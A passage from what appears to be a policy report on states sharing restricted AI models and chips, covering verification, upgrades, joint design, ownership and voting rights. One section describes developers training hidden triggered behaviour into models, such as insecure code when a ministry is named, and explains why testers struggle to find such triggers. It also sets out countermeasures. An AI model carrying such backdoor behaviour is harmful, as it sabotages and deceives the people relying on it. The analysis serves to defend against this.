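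Beijing's suspicion had some basis in American politics. In May 2025, two members of Congress had introduced a bill to require security mechanisms in exported high-end chips that would detect smuggling or misuse. The bill had not advanced, but it illustrates a problem with using chips that restrict their own use to make shared AI safer. The recipient could reasonably consider the giver's safeguard a backdoor.

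A model file is less worrying than a chip in one respect. If the recipient runs it on a computer with no outside connection, it can't send anyone data or receive an order to shut down. But it could still contain hidden behaviour. Its developer could have trained it to write slightly insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a particular ministry, or to give worse answers after a certain year.

Random testing is a slow way to find such behaviour. If it affects a share p of requests, the number of random requests a tester needs for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once is:

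n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Anthropic expected its undisclosed limit on using Fable 5 to develop rival models to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a tester would need about 10,000 randomly chosen queries for a 95% chance of getting at least one affected answer. The tester would also have to recognise the bad answer as deliberate, even though ordinary models also make many mistakes.

Finding a secret trigger phrase by trying every combination might take too long to be practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need more than 30,000 years to try them all. Testers would instead start with likely triggers, such as the names of their own ministries, but they couldn't be sure they had thought of the right one.

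A state that has a model's weights can check the model more thoroughly than one with only hosted access. The Indian Express mentions research that found numerical traces in the published weights of Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Nvidia chips. Weights can therefore contain evidence of a model's history that its developer might prefer to hide. Finding a hidden behaviour in the weights is likely to be much harder, because even the disclosed changes made with RMU are difficult to interpret.

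To check for deliberately hidden abilities, a recipient could fine-tune the model on a subject and see whether it learns suspiciously fast, as researchers did with Korean. But this is the relearning attack that the holder fears. If the licence forbids it, the recipient has to trust the holder's account of what is missing.

Some safeguards would help recipients trust a limited model without requiring the holder to share its frontier weights. The holder could send every recipient an identical file and publish its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A backdoor aimed at one country would then be in everyone's copy, and any recipient might discover it. Governments could also share their test results or pay a laboratory they all trust to examine the training data and methods. For a small narrow model, the developer could publish the data and code so a university could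 train its own version and compare the two. This is realistic for an X-ray classifier but much too expensive for a large general model.

### Terms that could make an offer acceptable

Consultation would be the easiest improvement. The Polish digital ministry complained that nobody had asked its opinion, and Lutnick's "fourth best" remark made the H20 neither more useful nor safer. A holder could avoid some resentment by agreeing on the limits with recipients before announcing them and by not publishing a ranking of countries. Polite wording won't satisfy a government that objects to the limits themselves.

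Scheduled upgrades are essential for general models. On Epoch AI's index, a five-point lead over the best free model would last only about four months. If the holder upgraded the shared model only once a year, the recipient would have something worse than a free download for the other eight months. The agreement could instead promise a fixed lead over the best free model, much like the House committee's plan for chips but without its aim of keeping the recipient dependent. Recipients would still need some assurance that the upgrades would arrive during a political quarrel, so depositing them with an international body would be valuable. An X-ray model depends less on upgrades because it can keep doing the same job for years.

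Joint design gives recipients influence over decisions that affect them. Before training begins, scientists from a farming country could, for example, ask the developer to keep documents on poultry disease, which a keyword filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* might discard. The developer might refuse, but the scientists would know what the model lacked and why. Recipients can contribute much more to domain-specific models. In the Indian monsoon programme, the useful forecast came from combining foreign models with local records and a local definition of when the rains begin. A government that contributes this kind of knowledge is a partner in the work, which makes the offer look less like charity.

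Local ownership would let the recipient change the model, keep the improved version and perhaps share it with neighbouring countries. Dennis and colleagues give an example of technology transfer without such rights. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, some green technology projects came with intellectual property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology to local conditions. A holder could give full rights to a crop-disease or tuberculosis model with little risk. With a general model, the same rights would let the recipient remove the limits by fine-tuning and copy the model to countries the holder never approved. The holder could reasonably offer ownership of the adapted version but forbid passing on the weights, though it would have little power to enforce the ban.

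Letting recipients vote on release comes closest to what Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want. Recipients could vote on which abilities the shared version should have and when to replace it. They would then be more than customers, but they still couldn't delay a frontier model they considered unsafe. A vote on the frontier model itself would let them do that, which is why Justen counts a veto over the leading project as sharing power. Holders are unlikely to give dozens of countries such a veto in return for very little.

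They might grant some influence to states that could otherwise become rivals. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a student essay on O'Keefe's plan, warns that excluding countries able to build their own chips and AI could produce competing coalitions. It recommends inviting those countries even if they don't fully share American values. This would favour middle powers, which have something to bargain with. A low-income country would need to negotiate in a group, perhaps with its neighbours, and might gain more by asking for technicians and reliable updates than by asking for one vote among fifty.
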